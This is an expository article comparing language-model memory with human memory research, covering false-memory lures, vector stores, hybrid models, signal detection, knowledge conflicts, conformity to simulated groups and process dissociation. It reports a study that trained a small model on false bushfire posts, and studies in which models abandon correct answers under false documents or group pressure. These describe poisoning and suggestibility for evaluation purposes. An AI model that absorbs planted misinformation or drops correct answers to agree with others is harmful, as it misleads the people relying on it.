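Language models learn which words occur together, so they might make the same mistake. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists totaling 120 words, then a recognition test. They also tested two small open-weight models. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, put 12 lists in a model's prompt and asked 168 questions about single words, using 30 versions of the instructions and format. Their false-alarm rates below are 100% minus the accuracy rates they published. The figures for people come from Roediger and McDermott's first experiment.

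| Who took the test | Studied words accepted | Critical lures accepted | Other unstudied words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 84% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
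| Qwen2-72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

The effect is far weaker in models than in people, and it varies from model to model. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani call GPT-4.1's result highly consistent with human behaviour, but the model accepted about one lure in nine, while people accepted more than four in five. Each test included only eight lures from lists the model had studied. Gemma-2-9B shows the human pattern most clearly, since it accepted a fifth of the lures and no other unstudied words. Qwen2-7B accepted more lures than Gemma, but it accepted just as many unrelated words, so its errors reflect a general tendency to say yes.

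A likely reason for the difference is that the list stays in the model's prompt. When Cao, Schooler and Zafarani had GPT-4.1 solve arithmetic problems between the list and the test, it still recognised every studied word.

The result changes when a system stores the words outside the prompt in a form that keeps mainly their meaning. Many AI agents save notes as vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieve any note similar enough to a query. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 DRM lists on two such stores, which accepted 58% and 21% of the lures. Qwen2.5-7B accepted none when the list was in its prompt.

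They also prove that a vector store cannot always avoid the error. Suppose the store accepts any word whose score reaches a threshold, and the score is a linear function of the word's vector. If a lure's vector is a weighted average of the studied words' vectors, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. For example, if three studied words score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, a lure whose vector is the simple average of theirs scores 0.88, so any threshold low enough to accept all three words also accepts the lure. Real lures' vectors are only approximately averages, and the proof allows for a small deviation. The proof doesn't apply to a system that can check an exact record of the words. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent that kept its memories as written text never accepted a lure, even when the experimenters corrupted up to 40% of the details.

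### A model with two kinds of memory

Some recent models, called hybrids, keep both an exact record and a summary of the text they have read. Their attention layers store a separate entry for every earlier token in an attention cache, which grows with the text. Their recurrent layers compress the whole text into a state of fixed size and update it with each token. In September 2026, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues tested each kind of memory alone in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They let a model read a list, deleted either its attention cache or its recurrent state, and then asked whether an exact word had been in the list.

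Each table entry gives the share of yes answers for associated words that were absent, unrelated words that were absent, and words that were present. The two largest models had only one run each.

| Model | Recurrent state only | Attention cache only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.87; 0.10; 0.98 | 0.00; 0.00; 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.89; 0.01; 0.93 | 0.01; 0.00; 0.86 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0.45; 0.00; 0.72 | 0.05; 0.01; 0.71 |
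| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.99; 0.18; 0.99 | 0.60; 0.56; 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29; 0.01; 0.48 | 0.29; 0.20; 1.00 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0.72; 0.00; 1.00 | 0.32; 0.11; 0.86 |

With only the recurrent state, the first four models accepted between 45% and 99% of the associated words, none of which had been in the list. With only the attention cache, three of those four rejected nearly all of them. The recurrent state seems to preserve the gist of a list, while the attention cache seems to preserve its exact words. In a separate task, models with only the recurrent state almost never found a particular item from a list, but they often followed an earlier instruction to answer in French or another language.

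The exceptions limit this interpretation. With only its attention cache, Falcon-H1-7B accepted 56% of unrelated words, so most of its errors were not specific to associated words. Qwen3.5-27B accepted the same share of associated words in both conditions, and with only the recurrent state it recognised fewer than half of the words that were present. The roles of the attention cache and the recurrent state may therefore be less distinct in larger hybrid models.

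Deleting half of a model's memory also puts it in a condition that did not occur in training, and some of the errors may come from that disruption. To address this, Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another, so that neither part was empty. The models usually took facts from the first text and their language from the second. This supports the general division of work between the two components, but the check did not include word lists. The intact models accepted none of the associated words, so the deletion experiment shows what one component does alone, not that hybrid models make these errors in normal use.

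### Sensitivity and response bias

Qwen2-7B's general tendency to say yes is a response bias. Signal detection theory separates such a bias from the ability to tell studied items from foils. The theory assumes that every test item produces some amount of evidence that it is old, and that the respondent says yes when the evidence passes a cut-off. Studied items produce more evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

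d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)].

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the respondent cannot tell studied items from foils. A negative c means the respondent has a lenient criterion, which favours answering yes.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani ran an experiment in which both quantities changed. It builds on the fan effect, which the psychologist John Anderson reported in 1974. The more facts people have learned about a person or place, the longer they take to recognise any one of those facts. The number of facts is called the fan.

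The researchers invented codes for objects and locations so that GPT-4.1 could not have learned about them in training. The prompt linked these codes in 980 pairs, and each code appeared in 1 to 20 pairs. The model then answered 1,960 questions, half about pairs from the prompt and half about new combinations of the same codes. The researchers repeated this with five sets of codes. They counted an answer as yes if the model gave "old" a higher probability than "new".

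| | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.970 | 0.988 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.169 | 0.525 |
| Φ⁻¹ of hit rate | 1.881 | 2.257 |
| Φ⁻¹ of false-alarm rate | −0.958 | 0.063 |
| d′ | 2.84 | 2.19 |
| c | −0.46 | −1.16 |

The model became worse at telling studied pairs from new ones, and its criterion (c) became more lenient, although the hit rate alone would suggest that its memory improved slightly. The researchers counted a yes by the same rule throughout, with a cut-off at zero log-odds of "old" over "new". The average log-odds rose from −4.7 to about 0 for new pairs and from 6.6 to 8.3 for studied pairs, so the cut-off was much further below the midpoint between the two averages at fan 20. A change in c describes the pattern of answers and doesn't show that the model adopted a new policy.

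The d′ and c values in the table assume that the evidence varies equally for studied items and foils. But at fan 20, the middle half of the foils' log-odds spanned 8.8, compared with 2.2 for the studied pairs. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani also calculated a measure that allows for unequal variation. Both that measure and their own d′ were lower at fan 20 than at their peaks, but neither fell at every step.

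The description of the foils at fan 20 is also puzzling. Each level had 20 objects and 20 locations, and at fan 20 the model studied all 400 possible pairs, which left no new combinations of the same codes to use as foils. This problem doesn't explain the whole trend, because false alarms began to rise at fan 3, where many combinations were unused. People show a similar trend over a smaller range. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, false alarms rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4.

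Other tests suggest that models are more easily misled by material that is in the prompt than by a related word that is not. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports a task in which 15 models had to decide whether each letter in a sequence matched the one two places earlier. When the letter had appeared one or three places earlier instead, the median model wrongly accepted it 79% of the time, compared with 4% for other non-matching letters.

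The same formulas make the word-list results easier to compare. For Roediger and McDermott's students, d′ was 3.13 between studied and unrelated words but 0.09 between studied words and lures. For Qwen3.5-9B with only its recurrent state, the figures were about 3.80 and 0.25. Both the students and the model could easily tell studied words from unrelated ones but could not reliably tell them from lures. However, the formulas assume the same cut-off for every word. If people demand less evidence for words that fit a list's theme, they will accept more lures even if the lures seem less familiar than the studied words. The acceptance rates for studied words and lures alone cannot show whether people used a lower cut-off for lures or found them about as familiar as studied words.

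A perfect score needs an adjustment, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. A common one adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of items. A model that accepts all 24 studied words then has a hit rate of 24.5/25, or 0.98, and Φ⁻¹(0.98) is 2.05. With so few items, the size of d′ depends heavily on the adjustment.

### Testing the weights with unseen sentences

All these experiments put the studied material in the prompt or in a memory built from it. A model's answer about whether "sleep" was on a list therefore does not show what training stored in its weights. To test stored knowledge, an evaluator has to put the material in the training data and leave it out of the prompt.

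Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, did this with 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters. Orhan trained each model on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, paired every sentence with a foil, and checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability. This is a forced choice, so a general tendency to say yes cannot affect the score. If p is the share of correct choices, d′ is √2 × Φ⁻¹(p) under the same equal-variance assumption, so 90% correct gives a d′ of 1.81.

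The easiest foils were unrelated sentences from the same blogs, harder ones were paraphrases of the studied sentences, and the hardest changed one word to a synonym, such as "obligation" to "duty". Almost all the models scored very highly after seeing each sentence once, and nearly perfectly after seeing it two or three times. A model that had kept only the gist could not have scored this well on the synonym foils, so the weights must have held some trace of the exact wording.

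However, a language model had written the paraphrases and chosen the synonyms, and the tested models might have assigned the human originals a higher probability even before training on them. A stricter score would compare how much each sentence's probability changed during training, but that change can also mislead. After one exposure to strings of random words, the models assigned those strings a higher probability than ordinary sentences they had not seen, partly because the training had made all ordinary sentences less probable. The models also passed a test that paired random strings they had seen with random strings they had not, which is better evidence of memory.

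Recognition was much easier than recall. After one exposure, no model could reliably complete a sentence from its first half, though most could after three. Orhan then trained one model further on news articles. Its recall fell sharply within about ten updates, while its recognition of the studied sentences lasted much longer. An evaluator who tests only recall can therefore miss a weaker trace still in the weights. These models are several years old and had no instruction tuning, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

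### Invented people and works

Most evaluators can't retrain the model they are testing, but they can ask it about things that don't exist. Psychologists developed this method to study people who exaggerate their knowledge. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with a long list of names, events and terms from subjects such as history, science and literature. About one item in five was invented. Claiming to know a real item counts as a hit, and claiming to know an invented one counts as a false alarm. Researchers use the rates of hits and false alarms to calculate sensitivity, which measures knowledge, and the criterion, which measures the tendency to claim it.

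Suppose one model labels 90% of real composers and 40% of invented ones as familiar, while another labels 60% and 10%. Both distinguish real composers from invented ones equally well, with a d′ of 1.53. They differ only in their criterion, −0.51 for the first and 0.51 for the second, so the first model's higher rate on real composers isn't evidence that it knows more. Training a model to answer "I don't know" more often could turn the first pattern into the second without changing the information stored in its weights.

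PRISM also uses invented subjects, but it gives the model unfinished sentences to complete, whereas an overclaiming test first asks whether the model has heard of the person. If the model claims to know an invented Italian composer and then supplies a birthplace, the claim is a false alarm and the birthplace is a cue completion.

The test works only if the foils are as plausible as the real items. A model could reject an odd-sounding name without knowing anything about composers, which would inflate d′. Novels published after a model was trained are useful foils because they have real titles and authors, although a famous author's name may still make a new title seem familiar.

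A model's claim that it recognises a name also doesn't show which facts it has stored. Its training data may have included many concert programmes listing a composer without the model learning where the composer was born. Evaluators can follow each claim of recognition with a question about a specific fact, again using similar invented names as the baseline.

### A false story learned in training

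Invented items test whether a model claims knowledge it never acquired. A model can also acquire false information in training and keep only part of it. Tian and Rizoiu studied this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), using Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of offences, and had charged 24 for allegedly lighting fires deliberately.

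Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on the false posts, corrected versions of them or neutral text, with three runs per condition. The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens in the false-post condition. Each resulting model received 12 requests for summaries, opinions or public briefings. None of the requests contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson.

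| Training text | Answers that claimed arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Of the 15 false claims, 13 came in reply to requests that did not mention arson, so a cue in the prompt probably doesn't explain most of them. The comparison with neutral training is stronger evidence because it shows how often the model made the claim without training on the posts. But the result ranged from 2 to 8 of the 12 answers between runs.

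Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests. Tian and Rizoiu compare this with fuzzy-trace theory, because the models retained the story but not the exact number. In a further experiment, they varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned arson arrests led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers when the passage gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when it gave 183. Passages that mentioned charges led to no such claims with either number.

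The comparison with human gist memory is only partly convincing. The models may have learned the exact phrase "arrested for arson" and reproduced it more easily than a number. A test could help to decide this by using foils, which here would be reworded versions of the claim that never appeared in the posts. If a model trained on the false posts also accepted the foils and a neutrally trained model rejected them, that would be better evidence that the first model had stored the meaning.

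Tian and Rizoiu also argue that the models kept the gist that the number was large. As training continued, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but most of the replacement figures were still far above 24. Tian and Rizoiu compared each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100. By the end of training, the replies fell on the wrong side in 86 of 96 comparisons. The models trained on neutral text were wrong in 68 of 96, often because they also answered 133, so much of the error did not come from the false posts.

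The evidence for the arrest story is stronger, although it comes from one small model and one set of related claims. It also shows that checking whether a model has absorbed a false report by searching for a single detail can miss many cases. A search for the number 183 would have missed eight of the 15 answers that repeated the false story.

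## Misleading information: when the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

In the 1970s the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a traffic accident and then gave some of them false information about it, such as a question that mentioned a yield sign when the slides had shown a stop sign. When they later had to choose which sign they had seen, the misinformed people were right less often than the others. *Planting misinformation in the human mind* (2005) calls this the misinformation effect and defines it as an impairment of memory. Psychologists have long disputed whether the false information impairs memory or people merely repeat it. The same question arises when a language model answers correctly on its own but wrongly after reading a false document.

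### Damaged memory or borrowed answer

Suppose someone sees slides of a repairman with a hammer, reads an account that mentions a screwdriver, and then reports having seen a screwdriver. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) describe several ways this can happen. The person may have missed the hammer and remember only the account. They may remember both tools but trust the account more, or remember neither and guess. Or the account may have damaged the memory of the hammer, as Loftus had argued.

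Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that Loftus's test could not separate these explanations. Suppose 40% of people remember the hammer and the rest guess between "hammer" and "screwdriver". The group scores 40% plus half of 60%, or 70%. Now suppose a second group reads the false account, and half of those who don't remember the hammer choose "screwdriver" because they read about one. The other half still guess, so this group scores 40% plus half of 30%, or 55%. Its score is 15 points lower although nobody's memory of the hammer has changed.

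McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore modified the test by leaving out the suggested item. People chose between the hammer and a wrench, which neither the slides nor the account had included. In the example, both groups would now score 70% unless the account had weakened the misled group's memory of the hammer, in which case that group would score lower. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference in six experiments and concluded that there was no evidence of impairment. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) lists scores for these experiments that average 74.5% without false information and 71.5% with it.

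Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that a choice between two items is too crude to detect a small memory impairment, because so many people are right by guessing. They cited an experiment in which people distributed points among four tools according to how confident they were. Misled people did worse even when the suggested tool was not among the options, though the effect was much smaller than in the original test. Loftus and colleagues accepted that a substantial part of the original effect came from people who had never stored the detail and tended to choose the suggested one.

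They also argued that a memory can blend what a person saw with what they read later. In one of Loftus's experiments, people saw a green car and later read that it was blue. When asked to pick the car's colour from 30 strips, some chose a bluish green. A test that offered only the original item and a new one would not let them report such a memory.

Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, found a different weakness in the modified test, which someone can pass by knowing that there was no wrench, without remembering the hammer. They showed 72 students slides that included a soft-drink can and a magazine, and then asked about each possible brand separately. Among students who had read nothing misleading about an item, 65% recognised the brand they had seen, compared with 43% of those who had been misled. Both groups correctly rejected 76% of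 the new brands. Of the misled students, 62% accepted the suggested brand and 19% accepted both the suggested and original brands, so at least some of them seem to have had both in memory.

McCloskey and Zaragoza answered that a student might reject the original can after remembering only the suggested one and assuming there was just one can. Tversky and Tuchin thought this unlikely in a cluttered office, and pointed to a similar result from an experiment that asked only one question about each item. That experiment doesn't fully settle the matter, because a student who remembers reading about 7-Up could reject Coke by making the same assumption, even if nobody asks about 7-Up.

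Payne and colleagues then combined 44 comparisons that used the modified test. Only 14 had been significant individually, but on average people scored 75.8% without false information and 71.7% with it. People who can't recognise the detail still guess correctly about half the time, so the 4.1-point difference corresponds to about 8 people in 100 who could no longer recognise it. The true figure may be smaller if researchers were less likely to publish experiments with the opposite result. False information seems to impair memory slightly, but much of the drop in Loftus's original test came from people adopting the suggestion.

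### A modified test for language models

A false document in the prompt cannot overwrite what a language model has stored, because the weights stay fixed during a conversation. But it can change whether the stored fact still guides the model's answer, and the modified test could measure that.

No published study appears to have given this test to a language model. The experiments on knowledge conflicts and conformity described below leave the suggested answer available, as Loftus's original test did. The design that follows is therefore a proposal.

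The evaluator first asks a question alone, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and then asks it again after a false document that names Sydney. The evaluator then compares the right answer with a foil the document does not mention, such as Melbourne. A neutral document of the same length serves as a control. If the evaluator can see the model's probabilities, they work much like the points that people distributed among four tools. The figures in this table are invented.

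| Prompt | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Share for Canberra against Sydney | Share for Canberra against Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 84% | 96% |
| False document, first model | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 8% | 96% |
| False document, second model | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 1% | 50% |

Both models would nearly always answer "Sydney" after reading the document, so the original test would show little difference between them. But the first model still prefers Canberra to Melbourne as strongly as before, so its stored knowledge still shapes the rest of its answer even though it has adopted the suggestion. In the second model, the document has removed that preference too, so the model is not using the fact even though it is still in the weights.

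Tversky and Tuchin's objection also applies here. A model may reject Melbourne without having stored that the capital is Canberra, so the evaluator should use several foils and check how the model ranks them when the question doesn't name the country. The facts also need to be moderately difficult. Payne and colleagues excluded comparisons in which both groups scored above 94%, because scores that high left no room for an effect, and many current models would score that high on capitals.

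The document must not mention the right answer or the foil, even to deny it, because contextual entrainment could make "Canberra" more likely after a sentence saying that the capital is not Canberra. Listing two options in the prompt may also give a different result from comparing their probabilities in a free answer, since the list is itself a cue. A model asked "Canberra or Melbourne?" after a document about Sydney may reply that neither is right. For questions with numerical answers, the evaluator can look for blends by checking whether the model gives a figure between the stored one and the suggested one.

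### How researchers build a knowledge conflict

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a prompt that contradicts what a model has stored. An experiment on such conflicts has to establish first what the model would have answered anyway. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, set out a procedure that later studies have adapted:

1. Ask the model a question with no documents, and have it write a passage of background information that supports its answer. Discard the question if the model replies that it doesn't know.
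2. Replace the answer with another of the same type, and have ChatGPT write a passage supporting the replacement. If the model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for instance, the new passage might name Jeff Dean.
3. Check with a separate program that each passage supports its answer.
4. Show the model its own passage and ask the question again. Discard the question if the answer changes.

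Xie and colleagues kept stored answers that were wrong because they were studying what the model had stored, not whether it was true. They treated the last step as a check that the model firmly believed its answer. The check is weak because the model has just read a passage containing that answer, and these models also followed most passages that contradicted their stored answers. Asking the question in different words, without a passage, would be a better test.

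Earlier researchers had produced false passages by replacing a name wherever it occurred, which created sentences such as one calling London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. Models usually kept their stored answers despite these passages. When Xie and colleagues used coherent passages written by ChatGPT, the models usually gave the passage's answer instead. The models had therefore resisted the earlier passages more because the passages were poorly written than because the facts were firmly stored.

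Xie and colleagues then varied the number of passages supporting each answer. The table shows how often three of their eight models kept the stored answer, out of the cases where they chose either that answer or its rival. The questions come from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works.

| Passages for and against the stored answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
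| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 for, 0 against | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

They call the models' preference for their stored answers confirmation bias. The label doesn't seem to fit GPT-4. When two equally good passages disagree, a reader who already has reason to believe one of them should keep believing it. Such a reader would have kept the stored answer more often than GPT-4 did.

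The order of the passages strongly affected some models. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B kept its stored answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. GPT-4's figures were 60.9% and 62.7%. An evaluator who tested Llama 2 7B with only one order would have badly misjudged how often it kept its stored answer.

Models may also fail to give their stored answers when nothing contradicts them. When Xie and colleagues supplied a single irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its stored answer only 9.8% of the time and usually chose "uncertain". Llama 2 7B gave its stored answer 6.3% of the time and an answer taken from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. Both models had given the stored answer without help and had repeated it in the last step of the procedure. If a model doesn't give the answer after reading a document, that is therefore weak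 evidence that it found the document convincing, and even weaker evidence that it had never stored the fact.

More recent models still often abandon correct answers when the prompt contradicts them. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in ten languages. They repeated each question that a model had answered correctly, adding one false passage in the same language. On PopQA questions, the models kept the right answer 13.4% of the time on average, ranging from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese. When a model had been wrong and the passage was right, it corrected its answer 81.0% of the time. They turned off intermediate reasoning in models that had it, so the results may not apply to the same models in normal use. None of the six was among the strongest available by late 2026.

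On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the models kept 28.4% of their right answers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher figure to stronger resistance when an answer depends on reasoning. The yes-or-no format could explain some of the difference, because a model that guesses will return to its original answer half the time, but will seldom guess the right name when a question asks for one.

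A model can still use its own knowledge when given a document that agrees with it. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, gave nine models true statements about a topic and asked them to describe it. With 30 or more statements, about a third of the sentences in the replies contained information not in the prompt. For example, given four facts about the Boeing 717, GPT-4o added that it seats up to 117 passengers. Some of the additions were false, so the share overstates how much the models recalled.

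### When other people give the wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants simple questions about what they could see, after several people working with him had all given the same wrong answer. Many participants repeated it. Such a group gives no reasons, so copying its answer is a purer case of social pressure than copying one from a document.

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the experiment for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers took factual questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and asked them again after up to nine simulated participants had all chosen the same wrong answer. The models gave that answer more often as the group grew. When the participants chose different wrong answers at random, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy hardly fell, so the participants' agreement mattered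 more than their presence.

Knowledge seemed to make the models less likely to conform to the group. Those that had given their original answer a higher probability were less likely to change it. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-8B-Instruct tended to conform more often in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity rate.

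Lucky guesses could produce much of that correlation. With four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers in a subject and guesses the rest scores 40%, and half of its right answers are guesses. If it knows 80%, it scores 85%, and only about 6% of its right answers are guesses. A model that gave up all its lucky guesses and nothing else would therefore conform on half of the questions it had first answered correctly in the first subject, and on 6% in the second. Group pressure may still help an evaluator find guesses, but a correlation across subjects can't show whether any one changed answer was a guess.

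Two further results suggest that the models still had access to some of the correct answers they abandoned. Adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer made the more easily swayed models resist the majority more often. A second wrong answer does not support the right one, so the model must have supplied the right answer itself. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the separate replies with one sentence saying that all the other participants had chosen a certain option. The models conformed less, although the information was the same. Repetition of the answer, and the contextual entrainment that comes with it, probably caused part of the original conformity.

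The group could also lead models to wrong answers that nobody had suggested, especially on PopQA and a counting task. This is the closest published evidence to what the modified test would measure. If a model merely adopted suggestions, its errors should match them. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many of these errors would have occurred if they had asked the question twice without the group, so some may reflect unstable answers.

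*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) shows that that control matters. Four small open-weight models answered 2,500 questions, then reconsidered after seeing replies from six simulated colleagues. When all six said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers on average. Qwen2.5-7B changed 7.4%, while Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each changed about 44%.

In the main experiment, the six colleagues were all right, all wrong, or split. In the split condition, three had the right answer and three had different wrong ones.

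| Model | Right answers lost: split group, then all wrong | Wrong answers corrected: split group, then all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1%, 95.5% | 55.6%, 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7%, 61.3% | 24.4%, 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5%, 18.4% | 3.2%, 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8%, 79.6% | 44.0%, 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6%, 62.9% | 32.7%, 51.5% |

Overall, models abandoned right answers 47.3 percentage points more often when the whole group gave the same wrong answer, and corrected wrong answers 18.8 points more often when the whole group gave the right one. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but acknowledge that the two figures come from different questions. The questions that needed correcting were probably harder, since the models had already failed them, and the group gave no reasons that might have helped.

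The choice of baseline also favours their conclusion. In the split group, the right answer had more support than any other, which helped models correct their mistakes and keep their right answers. Moving to a unanimous wrong group removed all of that support, whereas moving to a unanimous right group only added to it. The final rates differ less, at 62.9% and 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B followed the group almost every time in both directions, and for Mistral-7B corrections increased more than losses. Zhao and colleagues' results on PopQA also show little asymmetry. False passages overturned 86.6% of right answers, and true ones corrected 81.0% of wrong answers. Models may be easier to mislead than to correct when others supply bare answers, but the finding doesn't seem to extend to documents.

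A single user can exert similar pressure, and Shapira and colleagues found that even recent models from one company differ greatly in how readily they change their answers in response. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate how much a model knows separately from this tendency.

### Process dissociation

In 1991, the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced process dissociation, a method for this kind of problem. It compares a condition in which two influences favour the same response with one in which they favour different responses. Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, applied it to words shown so briefly that people might not notice them. After each one, people completed a word from its first few letters. If they used the word they had been shown even when told to avoid it, they had probably perceived it without being aware of it.

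For a language model, the two influences are stored knowledge and a cue. Let K be the probability that stored knowledge determines the answer, and C the probability that the cue determines it when stored knowledge does not. A helpful cue points to the right answer and a misleading cue to a wrong one. Then

P(right answer, helpful cue) = K + (1 − K)C

P(cue's answer, misleading cue) = (1 − K)C.

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves K. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with helpful cues and gives the cue's answer 30% of the time with misleading ones. Then K = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and C = 0.30 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75. The model appears to know 60% of the facts and to follow the cue on three-quarters of the rest.

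These equations assume that stored knowledge takes priority, so the cue has an effect only when knowledge fails. The cue might instead take priority, with the model consulting its stored knowledge only if the cue has not already settled the answer. The equations then become

P(right answer, helpful cue) = C + (1 − C)K

P(cue's answer, misleading cue) = C.

The same data now give C = 0.30 and K = (0.90 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.86.

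| | Knowledge takes priority | Cue takes priority |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of K | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Estimate of C | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Predicted right answers with a misleading cue | 60% | 60% |
| Predicted right answers with no cue | 60% | 86% |
| Predicted score on the modified test | 80% | 93% |

The estimate of how much the model knows therefore depends on which influence the evaluator assumes is dominant. Counting right answers after misleading cues can't show which assumption is correct, because both versions predict 60%. Asking the questions without the cue would help, provided that the model can't guess the answers in some other way. The modified test would also help. If a model that can't choose the suggested answer uses its stored knowledge where it has any, and guesses between two options where it doesn't, it should score K plus half of the remainder.

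Jacoby, Bishara and colleagues (2005) found evidence that misleading information can take priority over what people have learned. Across four experiments, older adults were ten times as likely as young adults to falsely remember a misleading prime, even when both groups had learned the material equally well. A model in which the prime sometimes "captures" the response fitted the results well.

The results for documents also fit the second version better. Zhao and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without a passage, and the models kept 13.4% of those answers when given a false passage. If knowledge took priority, K would be 0.134, which would mean that more than four-fifths of the original correct answers were guesses. Some no doubt were, but that many is hard to believe. If the passage took priority, K could be close to 1 and C about 0.87.

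### What the estimates assume

Both versions assume that K and C are independent, so that a cue works as well on facts the model knows securely as on facts it barely knows. Zhu and colleagues found that models gave up low-confidence answers more readily, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Suppose half the questions are about famous people, with K = 0.9 and C = 0.2, and half are about obscure people, with K = 0.3 and C = 0.9. If the cue takes priority, the model is right 92.5% of the time with helpful cues and gives the cue's answer 55% of the time with misleading ones. The formula then estimates K at 0.83, when the true average is 0.60.

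The error arises because the cue fails mostly on questions about famous people, whom the model knows well. If knowledge takes priority, the same mixture gives a correct estimate of 0.60 for K but an estimate of 0.81 for C, whose average is 0.55. Evaluators can reduce these errors by estimating K and C within groups of facts that the model answers with similar confidence.

The helpful and misleading cues must also be equally strong. Figures of 90% and 30% would also result if knowledge took priority, K were only 0.50, and the helpful cue worked 80% of the time and the misleading one 60%. In practice, the helpful cue is likely to be stronger, since a true suggestion usually sounds more plausible than a false one.

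Psychologists have questioned whether the method's assumptions hold in people too. Jacoby treated familiarity, the feeling of having met something before, as an automatic influence. Such an influence should not vary with the mix of items on the test or with how much attention people can give, but *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that estimates of familiarity changed with both. Jacoby (1998), in *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory*, found that the method behaved as expected when people tried to retrieve a word directly, but gave paradoxical results when they first thought of a possible word and then checked whether they recognised it. A reasoning model that lists possible answers before choosing one may create the same difficulty.

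If an evaluator tells a model to ignore a document and answer from its own knowledge, a model that repeats the document's answer may know the right answer but have failed to follow the instruction. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested six models on facts that each had first answered correctly. They then gave the models false information and asked them to combine it with their own knowledge. Apart from OpenAI's o1, few models kept their own answer in more than 10% of cases.

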